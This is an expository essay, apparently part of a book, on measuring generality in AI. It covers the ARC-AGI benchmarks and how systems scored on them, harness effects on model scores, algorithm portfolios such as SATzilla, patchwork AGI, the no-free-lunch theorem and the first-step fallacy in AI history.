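José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, and his colleagues separate a system's capability from its generality. They sort problems by difficulty and plot the share that the system solves at each level, a plot called an agent characteristic curve. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) defines generality as high when results vary little among problems of the same difficulty. A simple measure of generality is 1 divided by the average of the standard deviations within each level.

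The following table applies this to three imaginary systems that each attempt ten problems at each of four levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total solved | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | infinite |
| System Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| System Z | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | infinite |

X and Y have the same total score, but Y might be a specialist that solves every arithmetic problem and no spatial ones, while X solves any problem that isn't too hard. Z is as general as X but less capable. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses such curves to argue that an average score is not enough, because two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

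The measure depends heavily on which problems are in the set. If they are all Go positions, a Go program can be rated perfectly general. A program that fails every problem also gets infinite generality, because its results show no variation. The calculation also ignores preparation, so a program assembled from separate solvers, each written for one kind of problem in the set, could get the same curve as a system that had never practised on any of them.

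### The puzzles of ARC-AGI

Chollet published a test along with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the format. Each task has two to six pairs of coloured grids, which give the situation before and after some change. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented task of this kind, with letters for colours, # for grey and dots for black:

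```
Example 1     R . . # .   →   R R R # .
              . . . . .       . . . . .

Example 2     . . . . .   →   . . . . .
              . B . . .       . B B B B

Test          . . G . .   →   ?
              Y . . # .
```

Each coloured square spreads to the right until it meets a grey square or the edge. So in the correct answer, the top row ends in three green squares, and the bottom row has three yellow squares, then the grey one, then a black one.

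Chollet was trying to hold priors and experience constant. The tasks require only notions that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. No two tasks share a rule, so developers can't program the rules in advance, and a few pairs of grids aren't enough for ordinary neural network training. He could hold priors and experience fairly constant for people, but he couldn't control what developers put into their programs.

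According to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026*, the dominant strategy in the first contest, held on the competition website Kaggle in 2020, was a brute-force search over hand-written operations. The winner, competing as icecuber, wrote 142 operations on grids, such as rotating them, cropping them and filling enclosed areas. The program tried sequences of up to four operations on the example inputs, looking for one that turned every input into its output. There are more than 400 million sequences of four, but many produce the same grids, and the program stored each distinct result only once.

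icecuber's program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks. It would solve the task above at once if icecuber had written an operation that spreads a colour until something blocks it. Otherwise, it would have to find a combination of other operations with the same effect, or fail. In terms of Chollet's formula, most of the program's skill came from priors, which icecuber supplied after studying the public tasks.

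### Closing the way to brute force

Together, the 2020 entries had solved nearly half of the hidden tasks, almost all of them by searching for programs. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, Chollet and his colleagues removed the tasks that brute force could solve. Most of the new tasks also combine two or more rules. The icecuber program, which had solved 17 per cent of one set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, solved 1.6 per cent of the new ones.

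The designers also tried the tasks on people. In the launch statement quoted by Willison (2025), Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. He reported that language models without extended reasoning scored zero and the best public reasoning systems scored in single digits.

This evidence about people is weaker than it sounds. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that for some tasks, only two to five of nine people found the intended solution. Those tasks may have been hard, or they may have had several equally valid answers. The invented task above would have had more than one valid answer if the grey square in the first example had been at the right-hand edge. The examples would then not show whether the colour continues on the far side of an obstacle, so even a perfect reasoner might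 have to guess.

### Small networks that revise their answers

In 2025, two very small neural networks beat some much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1. One of them, Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of 40.3 per cent on public tasks. HRM drafts an answer and revises it over several rounds, using one module that updates quickly and another that updates slowly. The developers compared this arrangement to the brain.

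The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32 per cent, and used the public tasks to see how changing parts of it affected its score. A transformer, the standard network design for language models, scored within about five percentage points of HRM at the same size, so HRM's two modules contributed little. Revising its answers mattered much more, since a single round added 13 points.

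In another ablation, the foundation trained HRM only on the example pairs from the test tasks, without any other ARC puzzles, and the score fell from 41 per cent to 31. HRM always trains on these example pairs, in hundreds of rotated and recoloured versions, and only the test answers are withheld. When the network attempts a task, it receives a code number for that task instead of the example pairs, so it can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. Most of its score came from fitting the test tasks themselves, and relatively little from training on other puzzles.

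Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to update the answer, and repeats the cycle. She reported 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize awarded her paper its first prize of 50,000 dollars. She trained separate networks of the same kind to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, so TRM, like AlphaZero, is a general method for making narrow programs.

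Even the recursion may not be essential. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He reports that it matched TRM and HRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Like them, it trains on the example pairs from the test tasks and learns a separate code for each puzzle. The three systems have quite different designs, so this shared way of training is the most likely explanation for their similar scores.

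Such systems need far less experience than language models. Vakde counts about 1,000 puzzles, and he chose the test to find the limits of learning from so few examples. On Chollet's measure, these systems could be more efficient than a language model that scores higher. But they are efficient only within ARC, and a user with any other problem would have to collect suitable examples and train another network.

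### AlexNot

Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how well a program could do on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. It looks for a short program that accounts for the example pairs, scoring each candidate on its length and its mistakes. In the invented task, a program that spreads each colour to the right until something blocks it is short and makes no mistakes. A program that lists the colour of every square is also correct, but it's about as long as the grids.

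AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the most promising candidates and keeps the best results. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide which alterations it tries. These detectors rely on the same basic notions as the tasks, such as movement and counting, so most of AlexNot's priors come from people, as icecuber's did.

Case and Danger report that AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, or 16 tasks out of 120. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about 0.0035 cents. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a task. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together.

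These comparisons are a little uneven because AlexNot's own score is on public tasks, which its developers could study, while the 2025 contest scores are on private ones. Kaggle's leaderboard during a contest also uses different tasks from the final ranking, so the difference between 31.53 and 24 per cent only roughly indicates how much AlexNot added. Still, combining the two systems would have gained nothing if they had solved the same tasks.

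AlexNot also shows the limit of removing tasks that brute force can solve. The designers could only remove tasks that the search programs of the time could solve, and a better search with better hints later solved some of the remaining ones.

### General models reach 95 per cent

A score of 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and perhaps even 30 per cent, could therefore come from a purpose-built program. General language models soon scored far higher. The scores in this table come from hidden tasks, though the foundation uses different hidden sets for contest entries and commercial models.

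| Date | System | Kind of system | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | General model | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Built for the contest | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | General model in a harness that revises answers | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | General model | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | General model | 95.0% |
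| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | General model | 95.8% |

The 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's own figure, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the same number for GPT-6. ARC Prize had predicted that scaling existing methods would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2, and that it would take new ways of adapting during the test or entirely new systems. Developers changed how models reason between 2025 and 2026, so the scores don't clearly refute the prediction.

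Contest entries work under much tighter limits than commercial models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as 50 dollars for 120 tasks. Even so, the results differ sharply from those in olympiad geometry, where a few hand-written rules were enough to match or beat a neural network. No purpose-built system has come near 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so by the earlier reasoning about odds, a score that high is good evidence that a system isn't just searching somebody's list of grid operations.

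A general model can still be better prepared for one test than for others. An early version of o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, scoring 75.7 per cent. OpenAI told the foundation that this version had been trained on three-quarters of the test's public training tasks. This was legitimate, since the tasks are meant for training, but it makes o3's score harder to compare with that of a model that was not trained on them.

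### Games without instructions

The best check on preparation is a test that didn't exist when the developers finished the model. In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Someone working in an exams office with no written criteria would have to work out similar things, though on a much larger scale.

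The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

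Success with grids turned out to be a poor guide to success in the games. These scores come from ARC Prize:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.55% |

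Sonnet 5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.6 on the grids but about nine times as high on the games. This may be partly because some models were better prepared for the grids than their general ability would suggest. The games also require abilities that the grids don't, such as exploring and remembering what happened earlier. Some of the differences may also come from the harness.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

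OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each action, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

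OpenAI ran the public games with a harness that kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. The average could be this low even if people can solve every game, because anyone who gives up on a level or takes more actions than the median gets a lower score.

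The foundation replied that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort, of which these are four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
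|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning and shortens long conversations. The best run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, at 18,817 dollars compared with 26,098 for the best standard run. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more with OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort with the standard one.

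The 99.9 per cent score may be the truer measure of what Astra can do, because OpenAI's own products also preserve the model's reasoning, and a person would also do badly if they forgot their plans after every move. The context management contains no knowledge of the games, so it isn't a solver for the test in the way icecuber's library was.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues sceptically that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 per cent, which TNW still calls an enormous jump. The foundation takes a similar position on the standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down.

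In judging generality, what a harness contains matters more than whether a system has one. A harness that keeps a model's reasoning would help with almost any long task, while others contain help for particular games. One, designed around a small set of public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. We would expect gains from a solver built for the test not to carry over to other games. Astra's gain, however, held on hidden games that OpenAI couldn't have inspected.

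Neither of Astra's scores establishes how efficiently it learned in Chollet's sense. With context management, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But the number of actions measures only the experience Astra gained inside each game. If it had already trained on thousands of similar games, its total experience would be far greater than a human tester's.

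### Looking at how it played

Researchers can also examine how a system reached its score. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare these strategies with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong.

Astra's records show both general and specialised methods. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next few steps of its plan. In a separate test, the foundation let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program that found routes, then one that handled combat and another that predicted the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

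Each of these programs is a specialised solver, and most would be useless in the next game. Astra is general because it can work out what solver a new game needs and write it, much as Naik and colleagues' coding agent did for text replacement. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in the year's contest to The Duck, a much smaller open language model that also plays by writing and running code, in this case Python.

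This evidence about method partly answers Roitblat, but the foundation also cannot see the private reasoning that OpenAI's context management preserves. Outsiders can therefore see least of how Astra reached its answers under the conditions that produced its highest score.

Astra's eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3, measured on the same harness, didn't come with a comparable gain overall on other tests. TNW reports that Astra at first scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, the same score as the model it replaced. It improved on some long professional tasks and got worse on others, including scientific programming and customer support in banking.

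Other developers caught up within weeks. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46. The list omits which harness each model used, but GPT-6's listed score of 99.95 matches its result with context management, not its standard result. Several other models released that autumn scored below 6 per cent.

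OpenAI presented Astra's score as a sign that the era of AGI had arrived. ARC Prize described the model as real progress towards generalisation but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Each game in the test has fixed rules and a definite goal, chosen by its designer, that the player has to discover. In a workplace such as an exams office, there may be no such goal to discover, because the staff may never have agreed on one.

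## Can many narrow solvers add up to a general system?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that human intelligence was a collection of narrow parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes the mind as a large number of simple processes, which he calls agents, none of them intelligent on its own. A child might stack blocks using an agent called Builder, which only switches on other agents, such as one that finds a block and one that puts it on the tower. Minsky doubted that any single principle explained intelligence and attributed its power to the variety of its parts. If he was right about people, a large enough collection of specialised programs might also be general.

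### Minds made of parts

Minsky also thought the organisation of the parts mattered. When somebody pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds say there is now more water, while most children a few years older say the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the younger child may already have agents that compare heights, compare widths and remember that nobody added any water. The older child has gained a manager that ignores height and width when they conflict and relies on the memory instead. Papert's principle, which Minsky named after his colleague Seymour Papert, holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing existing skills.

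The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, arguing that evolution had produced many specialised mechanisms, or modules, for problems our ancestors often faced. Part of their evidence came from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink beer. Cosmides attributed the difference to a module for detecting cheats. Dan Sperber and colleagues later got people to do well on rules with no social content by making the relevant cases more obvious, so the puzzle is weak evidence for such a module.

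The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) popularised the idea of modules, thought it applied to perception and language but not to reasoning in general. He later raised a problem with applying it to the whole mind. If one module handles social exchanges and another handles physical danger, something has to recognise which kind of situation a person is in. That mechanism must deal with both kinds, so it is less specialised than either module. Clark Barrett replied that modules might work like enzymes, which all float in the same fluid and react only with molecules that fit them. No separate mechanism would then have to assign situations to modules, though each module would still need a reliable way to recognise its own cases.

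### From services to patchwork AGI

The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI as an industry in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Developers mostly build systems that each provide a limited service, such as translation. Drexler argued that a wide enough range of services could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, without any single system doing it all. Nobody would have to complete the range in advance, because one of the services would be developing new ones.

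Drexler's proposal to develop services for new tasks is a good answer to the objection that nobody can finish the list of skills. But developing a service for an unfamiliar task requires finding out what the task involves and what counts as success. A system that could do this for almost any task would already be general by the working definition, regardless of what other services existed. Drexler could accept that, since he attributed the ability to take on new tasks to the development process rather than to the services it produces.

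Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that such a system may arise without anyone planning it. A general ability could first appear across a network of cooperating AI agents, a possibility they call patchwork AGI, and they worry that developers who test one model at a time could miss it. Their example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

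Their main argument is that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper, more specialised agents and the software to coordinate them. They also compare the network of agents to companies and research institutes, which solve problems that no member could solve alone. This comparison is weaker, because the members of a company are people, who can each notice a misunderstanding or take over an unfamiliar job. Similarly, most of the agents they have in mind are language models with different tools, so a successful network would not show that narrow solvers had added up to something general.

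Tomašev and colleagues also argue that individual models have uneven skills and cannot complete long tasks. They cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Those measurements were below three hours for most models, but in May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The limits of single models are therefore a weaker reason to expect a patchwork than they were in 2025, though this does not affect the argument from cost.

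### How SATzilla chooses a solver

Small collections of solvers already work well. An algorithm portfolio is a set of programs for the same problem class, with a procedure for choosing which to run. The best-known example is SATzilla (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), a portfolio of SAT solvers. No single SAT solver is best on every formula, and the differences can be large. The table shows how many formulas three of SATzilla's seven candidate solvers solved within 20 minutes, excluding formulas that none of the seven could solve. The last column also includes hand-designed formulas.

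| Solver | Random formulas | Industrial formulas | All formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 42% | 73% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 13% | 50% |
| Eureka | 40% | 84% | 57% |

Anyone who picked the solver with the best overall score would choose March_dl04 and do badly on industrial formulas. The version of SATzilla for mixed formulas chooses separately for each one:

1. It runs March_dl04 for five seconds and another quick solver for two, which disposes of many easy formulas.
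2. If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla measures up to 48 features. These include the number of variables, how often they appear, and how much progress solvers make in very short trial runs.
3. For each solver, it predicts the logarithm of the running time from a weighted sum of features and products of features. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to the solvers' past running times.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best. If measuring the features takes more than a minute, it uses a fixed backup solver.

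On the mixed formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, including the time spent choosing a solver, compared with 389 for March_dl04. It also solved 20 per cent more formulas within the time limit than any single solver. Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) reports that SATzilla regularly won categories in the competition, and describes a simpler portfolio that chooses a solver by finding the most similar formulas in its records.

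SATzilla gained speed and reliability from existing solvers, but it stayed within one problem class, SAT. Its features are properties of logical formulas, and Xu and colleagues say that identifying such features generally takes an expert in the field. People can express scheduling, planning and hardware verification as SAT problems, but somebody still has to translate each problem into a formula.

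Choosing the wrong solver within a single problem class usually only wastes time, because all the solvers accept the same input and their answers mean the same thing. If a program had to choose between a SAT solver, a chess engine and a medical database, a bad choice could produce a useless or harmful answer.

Even within SAT, adding solvers can make a portfolio worse, because the selector sometimes picks the wrong solver and each addition gives it another way to do so. Xu and colleagues therefore tested every combination of their seven solvers, and the best combination for mixed formulas used only five.

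### Gaps between the parts

A task with several steps needs a suitable solver for every step. Suppose that a collection of solvers covers 90 per cent of all steps, that a task has five steps, and that each step is covered independently of the others. The chance that the collection covers the whole task is then 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Steps covered | Five-step tasks covered throughout | Twenty-step tasks covered throughout |
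|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. The collection would cover 90 per cent of five-step tasks if the missing tenth of the steps all belonged to the same tenth of the tasks, but only half if each incomplete task lacked just one step. The calculation also assumes that the system always picks the right solver. If it picked correctly for only 95 per cent of the covered steps, the share of tasks it could complete would fall from 59 per cent to about 46 per cent.

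The results also have to pass from one part to the next. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI needs shared communication standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which lets a model connect to outside tools and data. These standards make it easier for one program to call another, but they don't guarantee that both interpret a message the same way. If the third agent in the financial example reported revenue in thousands of dollars and the fourth read the figure as dollars, the analysis would be wrong by a factor of a thousand even though the message was in the correct format.

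Failures of this sort are common in practice. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined several systems of cooperating language models and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Some happened between agents, as when one did not pass on information that another needed or did not use information it had received. Unlike a SAT solver, a language model can at least request clarification from another agent.

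The hardest case is a problem that none of the solvers fits. SATzilla's backup solver helps when the features take too long to measure, but it can still solve only SAT problems. A selector that always picks the most promising solver on its list will pick one even when none is suitable. To avoid this, it needs some understanding of the problem and of what its solvers can't do. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun makes a related point about language models trained on experts' answers: developers can cover the common questions, but there is always a long tail of others. A collection of solvers is likely to have similar gaps, as Cyc's collection of facts did.

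A patchwork could ask people for help with the steps it can't do. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if people did only narrow tasks while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. They also suggest that a smarter coordinating agent could suddenly turn an existing network into a patchwork AGI. In that case, much of the generality would lie in the coordinator. They propose testing whether the network routinely solves problems that no single agent in it can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. The comparison should include the coordinator working alone with the same amount of computing power as the network, to show what the specialists add.

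### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

People who favour specialised systems often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Let X be a finite set of possible answers and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that gives each answer in X a score in Y. A search method examines m different answers one at a time, and may use the scores it has seen to decide which answer to examine next. For any two methods a and b, and any sequence d of m scores,

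Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function f from X to Y. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a sees exactly the scores d on problem f. It follows that any measure of success that depends only on the scores a method has seen has the same average for all methods, if every possible problem counts equally.

Averaged over all possible arrangements of prizes in three boxes, every method of searching for a prize performs equally well. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight arrangements. Whichever box a method opens first, it finds a prize there in four of them. It finds its first prize in the second box it opens in two arrangements and in the third box in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prize. A clever rule for choosing the next box doesn't help, because all the arrangements are equally common and the contents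 of one box are therefore no guide to the contents of the others. Wolpert published a similar result for learning in 1996, showing that every learner is equally good at predicting cases it has not seen when averaged over all possible rules that could have produced the data.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best on average over all possible problems, but almost all of those problems have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 combinations of inputs and 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 computer programs up to a million bits long, so they can describe only a tiny fraction of these assignments. Nearly all the rest need a description almost as long as the complete list of answers. People rarely want to solve problems like that. Moving one exam in a timetable, for example, usually doesn't affect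 most of the other constraints, and a search method can exploit this. If some patterns are more common than others in the problems people face, one method can be better than another on most or all of those problems.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a collection of specialists. A portfolio with a selector is itself a search method, so its average performance over all possible problems is the same as any other method's. Xu and colleagues' observation that no SAT solver dominates the rest comes from experiments on particular formulas and could not have been derived from the theorem.

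LeCun describes these results more loosely in *Learning Abstractions*, where he says that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with three colleagues, restates the theorem as the claim that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks together can help when they share structure but can hurt when they compete for the same parts of a network.

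### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had long objected to the term AGI. In a talk in Paris quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized". In December 2025 he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed publicly about this, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. For example, he said, people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through many continuations.

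Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. He considered a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess, with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

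LeCun and his colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They proposed that the field instead aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They said this was close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they objected to using people as the benchmark.

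Hassabis's argument from Turing machines implies that an ordinary laptop with enough memory is general, because it can run any program. But that ability doesn't help the laptop find the program that a new situation requires. LeCun's argument from the space of possible problems implies that every system anyone could build is specialised, so neither argument shows how two real systems compare in range. The two men are closer on that question than the exchange suggests, because LeCun also values the ability to learn new tasks, and people's invention of chess is an example of it. They also agreed that existing systems fell short. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

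The disagreement matters more for how to build a broad system. LeCun and his colleagues want the strongest possible specialists, combined where necessary into systems in which people deliberately design how the specialists work together. They argue that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is unlikely to match the best specialist at either. They cite neural networks that send each input through only some of their parts as evidence that even general models specialise internally. These parts, usually called experts, differ from the solvers in a portfolio because the network learns the experts and how to choose between them at the same time. Albert Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialised by subject in one such model, Mixtral, and found no obvious pattern. The model's choice of experts seemed to depend more on grammar than on topic.

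### Togelius on strategies

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, goes further than LeCun. In *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020), he writes that there is probably no general intelligence, only "a bunch of strategies" that use the same hardware, which in people is the brain. He thinks people seem general partly because they built most of the world they live in to suit their abilities, and that there are vastly more problems they have never met and might be very bad at.

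If Togelius is right that the human mind is a collection of narrow solvers, then artificial solvers don't have to add up to anything more than a collection either. But people also have strategies for acquiring strategies. Somebody who has never worked in an exams office can learn the job by asking colleagues, trying things and noticing what goes wrong. A collection without this ability would handle a much smaller range of tasks than a person, even if it started with more strategies.

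Togelius thinks a computer system with roughly the same abilities as a person is possible, but he expects it would have many parts that work badly together and be very hard to adjust. He doubts it would be worth the cost when people could build separate systems for the tasks they care about. Tomašev and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same economics. They think that if businesses keep buying cheap specialised systems and connecting them, the result could become general without anyone deciding to pay for a general system.

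## Is success on narrow problems evidence of progress towards general intelligence?

Whether or not narrow systems ever add up to a general one, people often treat each new success as a step in that direction. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives several examples. New Scientist wrote that people had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing. Sceptics answer that the successes are a biased sample. Their argument has six steps:

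1. Researchers can build and improve a program most easily when a problem has clear rules and a definite test of success.
2. Programs therefore tend to solve problems of this kind first.
3. The problems solved so far are therefore a selected sample of the problems people face.
4. A general intelligence would also have to handle problems without clear rules or a definite test.
5. A method that works on the selected problems may not work on the others.
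6. The successes so far are therefore weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

This conclusion is only about evidence, and it could be true even if general intelligence were close. Many sceptics have also claimed that present methods can't produce general intelligence, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### The first-step fallacy

The argument grew out of early work on machine translation. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. The program had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it raised hopes that high-quality automatic translation would come soon.

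The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised an international conference on the subject in 1952, came to think these hopes were an illusion. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones". An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, explains how counting the translations a program rules out can overstate its progress. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 versions remain. The program has ruled out more than 99 per cent of the versions, but it may have no means of settling the last four words.

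Bar-Hillel's example of such a word is "pen" in the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story in which little John finds his toy box. Readers know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopaedia. It would also have to draw inferences, since anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five.

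The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the criticism to the whole field. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described the same pattern of quick success with simple tasks, followed by unexpected difficulty, in game playing, problem solving and translation. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He later called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term Mitchell credits to Bar-Hillel.

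Dreyfus also expected that success on simple problems would not extend to harder ones, because he thought people could sense what mattered in a situation without examining everything in it and digital computers could not. He quotes a chess player who notices that a rook is undefended before calculating any moves. He predicted that computers would succeed at simple formal problems such as draughts, have very little success with chess and Go, and have none with riddles or ordinary language.

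### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people, while deliberate reasoning is recent and feels hard.

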